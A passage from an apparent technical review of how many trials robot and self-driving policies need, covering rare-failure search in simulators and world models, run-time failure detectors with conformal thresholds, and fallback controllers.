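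The team applied N-SCORE to existing results from a study that compared a pretrained policy with policies trained from scratch on single tasks. It covered five long tasks in simulation and five on real robots. The table gives the total number of rollouts:

| | Fixed number of trials | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

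Graded scores cut the number of rollouts by 70% in simulation and 43% on real robots. Most of the benefit comes from the scores, since an older sequential method did about as well when it used them (604 and 260 rollouts).

However, the graded test compares how far policies get through a task on average, and a policy can get further without finishing more often. On an apple-cutting task, the graded test detected a difference after 29 trials per policy, while no test of complete successes detected one within 50. Graded scores are very useful for choosing between policies during development, but a claim about the failure rate still requires counting failures.

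Recording how long each success takes also gets more information from a trial. Arkhangelskiy ran four policies on a Franka arm that moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins. Comparing the full distributions of completion times could distinguish two of the policies, GR00T and ACT, with 25 rollouts per object, while comparing success rates at a fixed time limit could not with 30. But a test of this kind detects any difference between the distributions, so it does not show which policy is more dependable, and the faster one may be less so.

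### Trials that share a setup

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. The towel-folding test used five starting arrangements ten times each, and if one arrangement is hard, all ten of its trials tend to fail. A common correction for groups of m trials is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of trials in the same group. With 50 trials in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the test is worth about 14 independent trials. If the robot will only ever face those five arrangements, no correction is necessary. Evaluators need one when they generalise to other arrangements.

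Operators, benches, lighting and batches of objects can all create such groups. Completing 3,000 tasks on one bench with one careful operator shows little about how reliably an arm would work on other benches or with other operators. To show that the arm would fail in fewer than 1 in 20 factories, an evaluator would need to test it in 59 factories without a failure. The city's heat-warning claim already treats each heatwave as one event, so showing with 90% confidence that the system catches at least 9 in 10 heatwaves requires 22 separate heatwaves without a miss.

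*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) shows that policies with similar success rates in a shared setup can perform very differently when the setup changes. In six of the ten tasks in one part of LIBERO, the object the robot has to pick up is in exactly the same place in all 50 starting states. X-VLA and π0.5 both succeeded about 98% of the time from the standard starting states. The researchers then moved the object by 4 to 12 cm, keeping only positions where a third policy succeeded at least 75% of the time. π0.5 succeeded in 89.5% of these trials and X-VLA in 22.1%. More trials from the standard starting states would have narrowed the interval around 98% without revealing this difference.

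Evaluators can reduce the problem by varying the conditions that will vary in use, running the two policies in random order, and not telling the operator which one is running. They should then calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related trials. Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement, for example, ran 2,000 starting scenes three times each and calculated its intervals by treating the results as 2,000 groups instead of 6,000 independent trials.

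### Decisions made after seeing the results

Tuning a policy on the test tasks can produce a high score with little general ability. *RoboLab* notes that LIBERO often uses nearly identical scenes for training and testing. Jiang and colleagues tested an extreme case on SimplerEnv, which has four tasks with 24 fixed starting states each. For each task, they trained a tiny policy on demonstrations that started within a few millimetres of the test positions. The policies succeeded in 91 of 96 trials in total. X-VLA, a broadly pretrained model about 40 times as large, succeeded in 92.

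Choosing the best checkpoint, or saved version, has a similar effect. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 90% and each gets 50 trials. The best of them will score about 96% on average, by luck. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect with a small policy on LIBERO. Picking the best checkpoint for each group of tasks gave an average of 97.6%, compared with 95.1% for the final checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of trials and reporting its result on another avoids the problem.

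Changing the success criterion can matter even more. Abuelsamen cites a hand-tracking method whose success rate shifts by almost 20 percentage points between two sets of thresholds applied to the same rollouts. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, ACT ranked third on average completion time relative to a human operator but first on its chance of beating the human's time on a single operation, so an evaluator who sees both results before choosing a criterion can choose which method ranks first.

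Updating the model after the test is probably the hardest mistake to avoid, because developers update models all the time. Ide and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 further on a single LIBERO task. Its success rate stayed at 100% from the standard starting states but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% when the object was moved, so repeating the standard test would not have revealed the damage. Settings also affect reliability. From the standard starting states, π0.5 succeeded 98.2% of the time when it executed ten actions between observations, but 85.7% when it executed 50. Trials without failures therefore count only for the version and settings that produced them, and a car company that replaces its driving model every few months cannot simply add up miles over 12.5 years.

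### What RoboArena adds

The RoboArena benchmark addresses several of these problems. According to Abuelsamen, seven institutions compare pairs of policies on real robots in double-blind tests, with thousands of rollouts in all. Using several laboratories makes the results depend less on any one setup or operator, and blinding makes it harder to favour a policy.

However, RoboArena does not report confidence intervals or the number of trials per policy, so readers cannot judge whether neighbouring policies in its ranking differ. N-SCORE's developers used RoboArena data to compare four policies, and their method distinguished all four with 1,419 trials. The older sequential method used 1,881 trials and still could not distinguish two of the policies after 641 trials each.

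RoboArena's ranking is also relative, so a policy can come first and still fail too often to be useful. Even 641 trials without a failure would show only that a policy fails less than about once in 200 attempts.

### Claims and the trials they need

These figures assume independent trials of one unchanged version and use 95% confidence unless the table gives another level. The comparisons assume that the two policies' outcomes differ in 30% of paired trials, and have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

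| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A success rate, to within 10 points either way | About 100 trials |
| One policy beats another by 20 points | 57 pairs of trials |
| One policy beats another by 5 points | About 940 pairs of trials |
| Warnings catch at least 9 in 10 heatwaves (90% confidence) | 22 heatwaves without a miss |
| An arm leaves fewer than 1 in 20 tasks unfinished | 59 tasks without a failure |
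| An arm damages an object in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks | 3,000 tasks without damage, or 4,700 with one case |
| An arm injures someone less than once per million hours | 3 million hours without an injury |
| A taxi has fewer than 0.8 fatal crashes per 100 million miles | 375 million miles without a fatal crash |
| A catastrophic failure occurs less than once per billion hours | 3 billion hours without one |

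## Searching for rare failures in simulators and learned world models

Developers find common failures quickly and fix them, so most of the risk left in a mature system comes from failures that testing has rarely or never produced. Real trials are usually too slow to find these failures, so developers look for them in simulation. This works only as well as the simulator reproduces those rare cases.

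### A thousand kinds of odd situation

Suppose a self-driving car fails in ten common situations, each of which arises once every 10,000 miles. It also fails in 1,000 rare ones, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, each of which arises once every 10 million miles. Together, the common situations cause a failure every 1,000 miles and the rare ones cause one every 10,000 miles, so the rare ones account for about 9% of failures. Once the developers have fixed the common failures, all the remaining failures come from rare situations.

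A million-mile test reveals only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds of odd situation. The car meets about 100 odd situations, nearly all of different kinds, and its chance of meeting any particular kind is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%. If the developers fix the failures in all 95 kinds, the car fails every 11,000 miles instead of every 10,000. Meeting 95% of the kinds would take 30 million miles.

Real situations differ in frequency, and a car can handle many that it has never encountered. But an evaluator can use the test log to estimate how much the log is missing, with a rule that I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised. The chance that the next odd situation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of odd situations seen. In the example, about 90 of the 100 odd situations are of kinds seen only once, so the rule gives 90%, which is correct. If nearly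 every failure in a log is unique, the developers still have most of their work to do.

### Plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability p is to draw conditions at their real frequencies, run the simulator n times and count the failures. The relative standard error of the estimate is about

1 / √(np)

Estimating a failure rate with a relative standard error of 10% requires enough runs to expect 100 failures. If a failure happens once in 100,000 runs, that means about 10 million runs.

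*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used 100 hours on an H100 data-centre chip for 4,186 runs in a learned simulator, each 30 seconds long. At that rate, 10 million runs would take about 240,000 chip-hours, or ten days on 1,000 chips. A large company could do that once, but not for every version of every policy.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes rare conditions common in the test and then corrects for having done so. If conditions x have probability f(x) in real use and g(x) in the test, the estimate is

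p ≈ (1/n) × the sum of f(x)/g(x) over the runs that fail

Suppose a car fails only when it meets a patch of ice as a pedestrian steps out. Ice is present in 1 run in 1,000 and a pedestrian steps out in 1 run in 100, independently, so the true failure probability is 1 in 100,000. The developers instead simulate each condition in half of the runs, so a quarter of the runs fail. To correct for this, they give each failure a weight of (0.001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5), or 0.00004. Averaging over all runs, a quarter of which fail, gives 1 in 100,000 again. They need 300 runs to get the standard error down to 10% of the failure probability, compared with 10 million if they sampled the conditions at their true rates.

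The reduction in runs depends on knowing what causes the failure. Suppose low sun also makes the car fail, in another 1 run in 100,000, but nobody has thought of it, so the test leaves it at its natural frequency. The 300 runs will almost certainly contain no such case, and the developers will report about 1 in 100,000, give or take 10%, when the true rate is 2 in 100,000. If a low-sun failure did turn up in a run without ice or a pedestrian, its weight would be nearly 4 and the estimate would jump to more than 1 in 100. Such jumps are a sign that the test conditions are badly chosen. Drawing some of the runs at natural frequencies limits the weights but requires more runs.

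The developers also need to know how often each condition occurs in the real world. If ice is twice as common as they assumed, their estimate is half what it should be, however many runs they do. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, raise this objection to earlier work that used importance sampling to assess a self-driving policy. They argue that the real distribution of environments is hard to model, so the resulting guarantees can be biased.

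### Splitting a failure into stages

Splitting avoids having to guess the causes in advance, but needs a measure of how close a run is to failure. Take a robot arm that hits someone's hand in 1 task in 100,000. The developers choose intermediate stages, such as the gripper coming within 40, 20, 10 and 5 cm of the hand, and finally contact. If a tenth of the runs that reach one stage go on to the next, then

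p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000

The developers start 4,500 runs and save the simulator's state each time the gripper first comes within 40 cm, which happens about 450 times. They then start 4,500 new runs from those saved states, with fresh random disturbances, and save the state of each run that reaches 20 cm. After five rounds, they estimate the probability of failure by multiplying the fractions of runs that reached each round's threshold. In the ideal case, where all saved states at a stage are equally dangerous, these 22,500 partial runs give a relative standard error of 10%.

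The method fails if the danger does not build up gradually. If the arm hits people because a camera freezes while the hand is still a metre away, distance is a poor guide to which runs to continue. The simulator also has to restore a saved state exactly. If a learned simulator relies on a memory of earlier images, the developers have to save that memory along with the latest image.

### Adaptive stress testing

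In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm controls a system's simulated surroundings and searches for disturbances that make the system fail. At each step it picks a disturbance, such as an error in a pedestrian's measured position, and the simulator computes the response. The algorithm receives a large reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each improbable disturbance, so it learns to look for the most likely route to a failure. Engineers first used the method on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions.

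The penalty is usually based on the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. For normally distributed sensor errors, an error of z standard deviations adds z²/2 to the penalty. One error of four standard deviations therefore adds 8, while two successive errors of two standard deviations add 4 in total. If either would cause a crash, the pair scores better because it is about 55 times as likely.

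The search algorithm finds examples of failures but doesn't estimate the failure rate. If it causes a crash in 200 of 1,000 attempts, the 20% measures how good the algorithm is at causing crashes, not how often the car would crash on a road. If it causes none, the car may be safe or the search may be poor. The examples are still very useful, because engineers can fix the failures and because the examples suggest which conditions to sample more often in importance sampling.

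| Method | What it gives | Runs needed for a 1-in-100,000 failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | A probability | 10 million | Cost |
| Importance sampling | A probability | 300 in the example | Misses causes that nobody thought of |
| Splitting | A probability | 22,500 in the example | Needs a good measure of closeness to failure |
| Adaptive stress testing | Examples only | – | Finding nothing proves little |

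All three probabilities are for failure in the simulator. They apply to the real system only if the simulator is accurate for the runs that fail.

### A world model as a test bed

With a world model, an evaluator can start from a photograph instead of building a simulator by hand, which requires modelling every object, surface and light. In RoboWorld, the policy receives a real image of the starting scene and outputs an action. The world model generates the images that should follow, and the policy acts on those. This loop runs for 30 simulated seconds, and then GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, scores the video from 0 to 5.

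To validate this, Jeon and colleagues ran eight policies from starting images in RoboArena, the benchmark in which several laboratories compare policies on real robots. The policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with their RoboArena scores, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a straight line. With only eight policies, the 95% interval is roughly 0.94 to 0.998, but even the low end is a strong correlation.

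The scoring rules matter a lot. World models often go wrong when a gripper touches an object, which may vanish. RoboWorld's rules give such a run 3 points if the video breaks down at the moment of contact and up to 4 if it breaks down later, since the policy had at least reached the right object. When Jeon and colleagues counted only complete successes, the rank correlation with RoboArena fell from 0.970 to 0.922. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge lowered the 0.989 to 0.944.

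Partial credit is a sensible way to rank policies, but it discards information a safety evaluator wants. If the simulated glass vanishes as the gripper closes, the evaluator can't tell whether the real gripper would have broken it.

Two other teams ran similar comparisons. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a world model on 30,110 hours of robot demonstrations, then adapted it and tested eight versions of OpenVLA-OFT in it. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model for each task on about 600 recordings of a robot playing with the objects. It tested four kinds of policy, each at several points in training.

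| World model | Reference | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld | Real robots | 8 policies, 4,186 runs in all | Correlation of 0.989 |
| PrimeSim | LIBERO, a physics simulator | 8 policies, 300 starting states each | Correlation of 0.99, average gap of 2.8 points |
| Interactive World Simulator | Real robots | 4 tasks, 20 starting set-ups each | Strong correlation, scores slightly too high on 3 tasks |

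PrimeSim ranked all eight policies in the same order as the reference simulator, but Davies and colleagues acknowledge that its use as a stand-in for physical robots remains an open question. The Interactive World Simulator was tested only on familiar situations, because the starting set-ups came from the same distribution as its training data.

### Simulators that make tasks too easy

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes a world model a good evaluator, using entries from more than 100 teams in a public competition. The 324,000 rollouts it reports are short segments, with 20 to 30 per episode, so they make up about 11,000 to 16,000 complete episodes. People rated whether each generated episode ended the same way as the real one and whether it looked right.

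Several competing models overestimated success on four tasks, including folding a paper box and pouring fries into one. Their videos looked plausible even when the policy's actions were poor. GigaWorld-1's estimates were closer to the real success rates, but Ma and colleagues still list underprediction of failures that involve contact as an unsolved problem. A likely cause is that most robot recordings are demonstrations, in which the gripper nearly always ends up holding the object.

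Learned world models can also underestimate policies. Davies and colleagues compared PrimeSim with a general video model they had adapted to the same tasks. The video model underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, although its overall correlation with LIBERO was 0.91. A developer who used it to choose the best version of a policy could easily have picked the wrong one.

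Image quality metrics are an unreliable check on how well a world model evaluates policies. In the competition data, models with more stable backgrounds tended to be worse evaluators (correlation −0.45). A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but doesn't show the effects of the policy's actions.

Davies and colleagues tested the physics more directly with WorldSimProbe, a benchmark that separately checks whether the simulated robot follows its commands and whether objects respond properly. One part covers pushing, pulling, rotating, shaking and dropping. PrimeSim scored 37.1 on this part, and the other five models scored between 22 and 25. All six did worse on it than on any other part of the benchmark. This is a concern for safety testing because many of the failures that matter involve dropping or hitting something.

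### Google DeepMind, Waymo and Waabi

Companies already use simulators of this kind. Google DeepMind tests its Gemini Robotics policies in a simulator built on its video generator, Veo. The developers edit images of real scenes to add unfamiliar objects or backgrounds, and they also search for unsafe behaviour. They compared the simulator's results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks, a larger check than most academic teams can run. Wang and colleagues note that such systems are often closed-source, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the comparison.

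The Waymo World Model, which Waymo introduced in February 2026, builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera images and lidar data. Waymo uses it to simulate scenes that its cars have almost never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. These simulations are a good way to find mistakes in the driving software. They are a much weaker basis for estimating the probability of a crash, because there are hardly any recordings of cars near tornadoes to check the simulated traffic and lidar returns against.

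Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, reported a realism score of 99.7% for its simulator in 2025. To measure realism, it recreates real drives in simulation, runs the same driving software in both and compares how the lorry drives. Pairing simulated drives with real ones is the right approach, but an average over mostly ordinary driving can't establish how realistic the simulator is for rare events. If the score meant that 0.3% of runs differed from reality, those runs would be 300 times as common as a 1-in-100,000 failure.

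### Why a correct ranking is not enough

A correlation of 0.99 does not show that a simulator is accurate enough to search for rare failures, partly because the correlation can be high even when the simulated failure rates are wrong. Suppose three policies succeed 50%, 70% and 90% of the time on a real robot, and 75%, 85% and 95% of the time in simulation. The correlation is exactly 1, but each failure rate in simulation is half the real one.

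The samples are also far too small to contain rare failures. If a policy failed in a particular way once in 100,000 runs, RoboWorld's 4,186 runs would have a 4% chance of including that failure. Removing the failure from the simulator would leave the correlation unchanged.

Simulated and real results can also agree on average when individual runs do not. RoboWorld's comparison averages about 500 runs per policy, so errors in single runs largely cancel out. To find a rare failure, the evaluator needs the simulator to predict a particular run correctly. Badithela and colleagues describe predicting the real outcome from a specific starting condition as extremely challenging, partly because the real robot can succeed once and then fail from what looks like the same position.

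A deeper problem is that world models learn from recordings that contain few examples of rare failures. If unintended touches and injuries occurred at the rates the sorting arm's claim allows, PrimeSim's 30,110 hours of training data would contain about three unintended touches and most likely no injury. The weather model trained without strong cyclones had the same problem.

Many rare events combine familiar parts, so a model that has seen plenty of ice and plenty of pedestrians may still simulate the two together quite well. The cyclone experiment partly supports this, since examples from another ocean were enough. But researchers have to check this for each kind of failure, and most published validations don't include that check.

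To test policies in extreme settings with RoboWorld, Jeon and colleagues edited starting images to look like mine tunnels, nuclear facilities and spacecraft interiors, then ran the policies in the simulator from 746 of these images. The scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena ranking, which comes from ordinary rooms, so the editing barely changed which policies did best in the simulator. The test included no real robots in these extreme settings, so it cannot establish how well the policies would work there.

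Search methods make these problems worse because, by design, they push the simulator into situations where it has little data. Adaptive stress testing in particular tends to find the simulator's own faults. If a simulated pedestrian flickers out of existence and the car drives on, the algorithm is rewarded for finding a failure. Engineers can rule out such false failures by watching the video or restaging the case on a test track with a dummy, but they have no similar way to notice a real failure that the simulator showed as a success.

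The judge also makes errors. In the GigaWorld-1 study, an automated judge gave the same rating as people for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos. For 0.84%, its rating was two grades away from theirs, which on the four-grade scale always means the ratings differed on whether the simulated outcome matched the real one. A judge that wrongly reported a failure in 0.84% of runs would produce 840 false alarms for every real failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs.

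An evaluator can directly test whether a world model is reliable for a particular kind of failure. One way is to remove all examples of that failure from the training data and see whether the model still produces it under the right conditions. Another is to collect real failures, replay each in the model from the same starting state, and count how many it reproduces. To show with 95% confidence that the model reproduces at least 90% of such failures, the evaluator needs at least 29 real ones, and the model must reproduce them all. The evaluator would have to find a safe way to stage failures that damage things or hurt people.

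### Adding a few real trials

Badithela and colleagues offer a partial answer in a method called SureSim, which they published in October 2025. It uses many simulated runs, plus a small number of real runs that each have a simulated twin with the same object in the same position. The estimate is

real success ≈ average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

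Suppose a policy scores 90% over 1,000 simulated runs. In 60 paired tests, it scores 80% on the real robot and 88% in simulation. The simulator overestimates the score by 8 points in these pairs, so the corrected estimate is 82%. The method then computes a confidence interval that is valid for any sample size and any amount of simulator error, provided that the evaluator draws the test cases at random from the conditions the claim covers.

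The simulation helps more when the difference between paired real and simulated scores varies less from case to case. For it to help at all, that difference must vary less than the real scores do. If real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between paired scores, which is a much stricter test than agreement between averages.

The team tried the method on a Franka arm that moved about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, with a hand-built physics simulator as the partner. All the comparisons used 60 pairs and 90% confidence:

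| Policy and conditions | Correlation within pairs | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | About −0.05 | None |

For the policy trained on one object, adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16 percentage points. But when Badithela and colleagues increased the number of simulated runs for π0 to 50,000, the interval stopped shrinking at about 5,000 runs, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs.

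In the last row, π0 did well from the three easier positions, so its real scores varied little and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. This is discouraging for anyone interested in rare failures, because tests will produce more results like this as policies become more reliable.

By the rule of three, if the simulator and the robot agree in all 60 pairs, they could still disagree in up to 5% of runs. Even a million simulated runs without a failure would then show only that the robot's failure rate is below about 5%. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 with this method would take about 300,000 pairs, which requires as many real trials as testing without the simulator.

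Evaluators can establish how rare a failure is with far fewer real trials if they choose which trials to run. Suppose a hand reaches into the sorting arm's workspace in 1 task in 1,000. If the arm avoids a dummy hand in all 60 staged trials, it hits a hand in fewer than 5% of such cases, and so in fewer than 1 in 20,000 tasks. Without staging, evaluators would have to run 60,000 tasks without a hit to show the same. Simulation can help them decide what to stage, and Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating real trials where the simulator and the robot differ most.

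This is importance sampling on a real robot, and it has the same weaknesses. The evaluator needs to know how often hands reach in during actual use, and the bound covers only the situations somebody thought to stage.

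## Detecting failure during operation and falling back

A robot or car in use will meet some conditions that nobody staged in testing. A failure detector scores each run in progress and raises an alarm when the run seems to be going wrong. The safety this adds depends on how many failures the detector misses and what the system does after an alarm.

### Reading a policy's internal state

A VLA's neural network computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, between receiving an image and outputting a motion. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses them to predict whether the current run will fail. In the paper's plots of hidden states from the policy π0-FAST on ten simulated tasks, failing runs from different tasks tended to end up in the same region. In one run, the states moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot.

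To build the detector, the developers ran each policy many times, labelled each run a success or a failure, and trained a small network to compute a failure score from the policy's hidden states at each step. The network has one or two layers and adds less than a millisecond to each prediction. Another approach samples ten candidate actions from the policy and measures how much they differ, which made π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

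The LIBERO simulator ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs are always the longest, and a failure detector that only measured elapsed time would score perfectly. SAFE avoided this by comparing all runs of a task over the same length of time.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Most of the recent detectors set the error threshold for their scores using conformal prediction, which derives it from held-out data. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. The main assumption is that new cases resemble the held-out ones.

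Suppose developers have 99 successful runs that the detector did not train on, and they note the highest failure score in each. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of 100 positions in the ranking, from below all 99 scores to above them all. If the threshold is the 90th smallest score, the new run exceeds it in only ten of those positions, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%. With n runs and a false-alarm limit of α, the threshold is the score with rank

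(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

A 1% limit needs at least 99 successful runs, because with fewer the required rank is higher than n.

A fixed threshold works badly when scores drift upwards during normal runs, as they do in the version of SAFE that adds up its scores over time. Developers can instead average the score at each moment over one set of successful runs. For each of 99 other successful runs, they then find the largest gap by which the score exceeds that average, and take the 90th smallest of these gaps. The threshold at each moment is the average plus this gap. Because the calculation uses each run's largest gap, the 10% limit on false alarms applies to the whole run, however many steps it has.

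The 10% false-alarm rate is guaranteed only on average, across many sets of 99 runs and across tasks. With any one set of runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 5% to 17%. The rate could also differ between tasks, for example 2% for opening drawers and 40% for lifting cups. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that a guarantee for each set of conditions is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

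Above all, the guarantee does not cover missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed runs. A detector that output random numbers would meet the 10% limit on false alarms and miss 90% of failures. Developers could limit misses to 10% by applying the same rule to 99 failed runs and using the 10th smallest score as the threshold. But this would not limit false alarms, and it would require 99 failures that resemble future ones.

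### Unfamiliar tasks and changed conditions

SAFE was tested on a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, each with 30 successful and 30 failed runs. The ROC-AUC is how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one, so guessing gives 50%. The better version of SAFE reached 87% on tasks it had trained on but only 64% on tasks it had not. In simulation it averaged 78% on unfamiliar tasks. The conformal limit also failed to carry over, with false alarms exceeding it on three of five benchmarks.

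Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested SAFE under clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. They also built a version that trains and calibrates on runs with some of these changes added. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of failures caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

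The table gives F1 scores averaged over false-alarm limits from 10% to 90%:

| | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST outscored SAFE in every test, but for π0 on the real arm, a rule that always predicts failure outscored both. The rule did well partly because failures were common. Its F1 score of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the test runs failed, and if only 1% had failed, it would have scored 0.02. But the detectors also missed most of the failures. At a 10% false-alarm limit, SAFE's F1 score was 0.17 and SAFECAST's was 0.30, which means they caught roughly a tenth and a fifth of the failures, respectively.

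A shortage of data may have contributed. SAFE's calibration set for this policy contained only 14 successful runs, and under the simple rank rule, a 10% limit therefore sets the threshold at the highest score in that set. Simulation can help. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs scored 0.52, against 0.48 for one trained and calibrated on the smaller set of real runs. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee when conditions change and may still do poorly under changes they did not include.

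### Timing and long tasks

A failure alarm is much more useful before the failure than after it. SAFE's training makes precise timing difficult because it labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including the normal steps at the start. With π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures immediately after the first step. It was probably detecting starting scenes that the policy handles badly, which is useful for deciding whether to decline a task but doesn't help catch a mistake halfway through.

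*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) first trained a detector on warning signs in the robot's commands, such as a frozen arm or consecutive action chunks that contradict each other. People then marked when the failure began in only 15% of the runs from the training tasks, those about which the detector was least certain. On unfamiliar tasks with π0, the detector distinguished failing steps from normal ones with an AUC of 90.5%, compared with 76.6% for SAFE. With OpenVLA, it was no better than SAFE, and both were below 70%.

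Training a failure detector may not require marking the moment of failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) train a detector so that the worst moment of a failed run scores higher than the worst moment of a successful one, and so that scores stay high after their sharpest jump. The alarms came close to the moment of failure that people had marked, although the detector was not trained on those marks.

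Failures are harder to detect in long tasks because the same image can mean different things at different stages. A cup on the table, for example, is normal before a grasp but indicates a failure after one. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the detector a world model's predictions of the results of the policy's next commands. On simulated household tasks averaging 8,557 steps, the detector's balanced accuracy was 0.78, against 0.64 for the best earlier method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. These scores use the false-alarm limit that gave each method its best result, so an operator who has to set the limit in advance should expect lower accuracy.

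Foresight needs no access to the policy's hidden states, but a detector trained on one policy may not work on another. A detector trained on runs of π0.5 worked well on the smaller policy ACT (ROC-AUC 0.94), while one trained on ACT did little better than chance on π0.5 (0.56). Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes corrects its mistakes, which a detector trained on ACT may treat as failures. An operator should retest the detector whenever the policy changes, even if the new policy is better.

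### Most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of runs fail, and a detector catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 10% of successful runs. In 10,000 runs, it catches 80 of the 100 failures and raises 990 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms are real. The result depends heavily on how often the policy fails:

| Share of runs that fail | Real alarms in 10,000 runs | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
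|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

Researchers usually test detectors on data like the top row. For example, half of SAFE's runs on the real arm were failures, by design. The same detector looks far worse on a policy that fails rarely enough to be sold.

For the sorting arm that does 60 tasks an hour, a 10% false-alarm rate means about six false alarms an hour. If each one calls a technician, the arm needs help in about 1 task in 10 because of false alarms alone, which is more than the claimed rate of fewer than 1 in 20. People who answer a dozen false alarms for each real one also tend to stop checking carefully. If 1% of tasks fail and the detector still catches 80% of those failures, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8% for half the alarms to be real.

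### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the simplest response to an alarm, but it is not always safe. For a robot arm at a bench, stopping only delays the task by a few seconds. But a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and a humanoid that cuts power to its legs in mid-stride will fall and may hit someone nearby. An arm carrying a pan of boiling water has to put the pan down before it stops.

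The cost-loss rule for heat warnings applies here too. If only 7% of alarms are real, stopping is justified only if the failure it might prevent would be at least 13 times as harmful. Stopping a bench arm easily meets that condition, but stopping a car on a motorway may not. The safe response for the car is a manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder, which requires working sensors.

Asking a person works when the machine can wait safely for an answer. A remote operator who takes 20 seconds to understand the scene can help a robot that has paused in front of a cupboard, but not a car that is about to hit something.

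### Fallback controllers

A fallback controller is a simpler, separately checked controller that takes over when the main one cannot be trusted. The standard design is Simplex, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. The complex main controller normally runs the machine, and a small piece of switching software hands control to the fallback early enough for it to keep the machine safe. Engineers then only have to prove that the fallback and the switch are safe, and the proof stays valid when a company retrains the main controller. Waymo uses an onboard validation layer in a similar role.

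The difficult part is switching early enough. One method is to calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the machine could get into before the next check, whatever the policy commands. If the fallback could still prevent harm from all of those states, the policy keeps control. For an arm with a top speed v that brakes at a rate a, with checks τ seconds apart and a person walking towards it at speed w, the gap has to be at least

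vτ + v²/2a + w(τ + v/a)

The gap between the arm and a person must cover the distance the arm travels before the next check and while braking, plus the distance the person walks in that time. If the arm moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, checking once per half-second action chunk requires a gap of 1.7 metres. Checking every hundredth of a second reduces it to 45 centimetres. The check should therefore run separately from the policy and much more often.

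A barrier function is a number that measures the remaining safety margin, such as the actual gap minus the gap needed. The software might require that

margin after the next step ≥ 0.9 × margin now

As a result, a margin that starts above zero never reaches zero. When the policy's command would break this rule, the software substitutes the closest command that follows it, so the robot slows down gradually near people instead of stopping abruptly.

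Both methods need an accurate model of the machine and a reliable measurement of where people are. They also cover only hazards that engineers can write as a formula. A rule about distance, for example, does not stop an arm from crushing a paper cup or leaving one dirty.

### Retrying, and noticing that something went wrong

A robot can also try again, but this helps only if it notices the failure and does something different. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) tested this with general-purpose models that control a simulated arm by calling software tools. Each of their 40 tasks contains a hidden trap that defeats the obvious approach, such as a lock that only turns anticlockwise. The arm has up to three attempts at each of 120 versions of these tasks.

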